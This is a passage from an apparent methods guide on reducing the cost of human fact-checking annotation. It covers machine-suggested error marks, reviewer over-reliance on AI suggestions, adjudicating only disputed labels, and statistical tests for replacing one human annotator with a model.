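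Reviewers can also be too trusting. Riley and colleagues planted false marks and measured the share that reviewers left unchanged. The median was 9% for Chinese–English and 14% for English–German, but one reviewer kept 79%. A project that relies on reviewers could screen them with planted false marks, as the basketball study screened annotators with an error-finding test.

### Starting from machine suggestions

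In 2021, Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task (a competition) to find cheaper ways of checking basketball reports. *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy* (Garneau and Lamontagne, 2021) describes the most accurate entry, which combined automatic error marking with one annotator. Simple rules looked up names and numbers in the game's statistics, and classifiers flagged words that were likely to be wrong. The annotator then went through each report sentence by sentence, correcting the marks and adding new ones.

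Thomson and Reiter scored the entry on 30 reports with 622 errors, using a reference list based on three annotators' marks.

| Type of error | Recall of automatic marks | Recall after the annotator's check | Precision after the annotator's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 59% | 92% | 94% |
| Number | 44% | 86% | 88% |
| Word | 36% | 68% | 73% |
| Context | 0% | 75% | 40% |
| Not checkable | 50% | 24% | 39% |
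| All | 50% | 84% | 88% |

The overall recall of 84% is similar to that of the three original annotators (82–87%), who had an advantage because they helped make the list. The comparison is rough because the two studies seem to have used different rules for matching marks.

The annotator spent 10 to 15 minutes on each report. By Thomson and Reiter's figures, three annotators would have spent 20 to 30 minutes each, or 60 to 90 minutes in total, so the annotation time fell by at least 75%. But Garneau and Lamontagne also spent about 4 hours learning the task and 8 hours building the system. Including the 60 practice reports, the project took 30 to 35 hours, or 20 to 23 minutes per report. Much of the time saved came from using one annotator instead of three.

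Nobody checked the same reports without suggestions, so the study can't show how much the suggestions helped. Practice clearly mattered, because the annotator's recall rose from 66% on the practice reports to 84% on the later ones, even though the automatic marks alone found about half the errors in both. The annotator was new to basketball and took several reports to realise that "led the bench" refers to players who didn't start the game. For statements that can't be checked, recall fell from 50% with the automatic marks alone to 24% after the annotator's review, so the annotator must have removed or relabelled some correct marks.

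Krishna and colleagues compared how well people found errors with and without a tool's suggestions. They chose the best 4 of 23 candidates as annotators and gave them three minutes to find the errors in each summary of a news article. The now outdated GPT-3.5 had written the summaries and added subtle errors. In half of the 96 checks, the annotators also saw the tool's suggested corrections and links to evidence in the article. They found 62% of the wrong words without this help and 79% with it. The time limit was the same in both cases, so the experiment shows that the help improved recall, but not whether it saves time.

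The experiment has no separate results for wrong or incomplete suggestions. In Krishna and colleagues' evaluation on ordinary summaries, 95% of the words the tool flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 40% of all the wrong words, so incomplete suggestions were the bigger risk.

For example, suppose an annotator would find 62% of the errors unaided, and a tool suggests 40% of them. If the annotator accepts those and searches for the rest as carefully as before, recall rises to 77%. If the annotator searches less carefully and finds only 31% of the rest, recall falls to 59%, slightly worse than with no tool. If the annotator only approves suggestions and doesn't search for other errors, recall is 40%.

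Krishna and colleagues could make the tool flag more words, but its precision fell sharply, to about 40% at 60% recall. For every 100 wrong words in the text, an annotator would see 150 flagged words, 60 of them wrong and 90 correct. They didn't test whether people work better with these longer lists.

Better tools leave fewer errors for people to find. The LLM judge in the medical study found 71–80% of the listed errors, far more than this tool. But combining several tools doesn't guarantee a complete list. In the 2021 competition, every automatic entry missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. One was the claim that Ben McLemore was "the only other Net" to score at least ten points, which requires checking the scores of all the other players.

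Better models can also be more persuasive when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people rely too much on models when checking facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate overall, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdicts, explanations and confidence. People trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

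Evidence alone can make people too cautious, though. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers based on documents. They accepted more answers when they also saw a model's explanation. When they saw the most relevant passages, they accepted fewer and tended to trust the AI too little. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants considered the evidence most important, whether or not they saw explanations, so it makes sense to link every suggestion to its evidence.

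Annotators can also check the text before they see any suggestions, as the specialists did in the study by Huang and colleagues. This protects their independent judgement but saves less time. Suggestions may save little time anyway when people search the text properly. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study marked about two more errors for every one the automatic systems had marked, and their marks were better than when they worked without suggestions. But they were only 12% faster in one language pair and 2% faster in the other.

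### Calling a third person only when two disagree

If two annotators give a statement the same label, a third can't change the majority, so asking the third only about disagreements gives the same result as asking all three about every statement.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 statements, 100 of them wrong, with the same false-alarm rate of 1% and annotators who work independently.

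| | Recall of 85% | Recall of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Statements sent to the third person | 43 | 50 |
| Total labels, instead of 3,000 | 2,043 | 2,050 |
| Errors found if the third person labels disputed statements without seeing the marks | 94 | 10 |
| Errors found if the third person checks the marks against evidence and is always right | 98 | 36 |
| Errors that both of the first two overlooked | 2 | 64 |

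Bringing in a third person only when the first two annotators disagree saves about a third of the labels in both cases. It works well with thorough annotators, especially if the third person investigates the disputed marks instead of casting another vote. With annotators who miss most errors, 64 of the 100 errors never reach the third person because the first two both miss them.

The saving also depends on sending the third person only the disputed statements. If a report contains 20 errors and each annotator finds 85% of them, the two will find exactly the same errors less than 1% of the time. Sending the whole report to a third person after any disagreement would therefore save almost nothing.

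Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, studied a more elaborate rule for projects that plan many labels per item. A statistical model estimates how likely an annotator is to disagree with the eventual majority on a particular item, based on the annotator's record and how ambiguous the item seems. If the risk is high, the platform cancels that label before the annotator does the work. It cancels a label only if the item already has at least three others and no more than 20% of them are in the minority, so if there are only three or four, they must all agree.

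Liao and colleagues simulated the rule on about a million answers to simple questions about street images, such as whether an object was a human being. Each question had 5 to 12 answers, and each answer took 0.9 seconds on average. The rule would have cancelled 35% of the answers and saved about 92 hours of work, while leaving more than 99.9% of the majority answers unchanged. Cancelling the same share at random changed more of the majority answers.

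These savings don't carry over to a project that plans three annotators per text, because the rule can't cancel any of the first three labels on an item. The rule is also risky for fact-checking, even with more annotators, because the labels it cancels are those most likely to differ from the majority. When annotators miss many errors, the person who disagrees may be the only one who noticed the mistake. Liao and colleagues measured success by whether the majority answer stayed the same, so their result doesn't show whether that answer was true.

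### Replacing one annotator with a model

Another way to save money is to keep two human annotators and use a model's label as the third. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for whether this is justified. The test requires items with at least three human labels each, but the same people don't have to label every item.

The test draws a random sample of the items and picks three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label, compares alpha before and after, and repeats this several hundred times with new samples. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10% in more than about 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

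Omar and colleagues use panels of three because larger panels need more human labels and gave only modest gains in their simulations. They suggest about 100 items based on the same simulations, in which models more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time.

Fact-checking will often need more than 100 items. Most of these simulations used four labels, and Omar and colleagues say that tasks with two labels need more items. Factual errors can also be rare, and if 10% of statements are wrong, a sample of 100 contains only about ten errors.

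If a model passes a test on 100 of 1,000 statements, two people rather than three can label the other 900. The project then needs 2,100 human labels instead of 3,000, or 30% fewer. But researchers can't assume a model will pass. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of various kinds, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

A model can pass the test without producing useful labels, because when people barely agree, replacing one of them with a poor model makes little difference. In the simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2, which would exclude the medical study, where alpha was 0.15.

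The test also cannot detect errors that the model and the people all miss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong, but only 25 of the errors are easy to notice. Each person finds a random 20 of those 25, the model finds all 25, and nobody marks anything else. Alpha is about 0.80 for three people and rises to 0.86 when the model replaces one of them. With enough items, the model would pass the test even though both it and the people missed the other 75 errors. Researchers need errors they already know about to discover such a gap, such as planted errors that are as hard to notice as the real ones.
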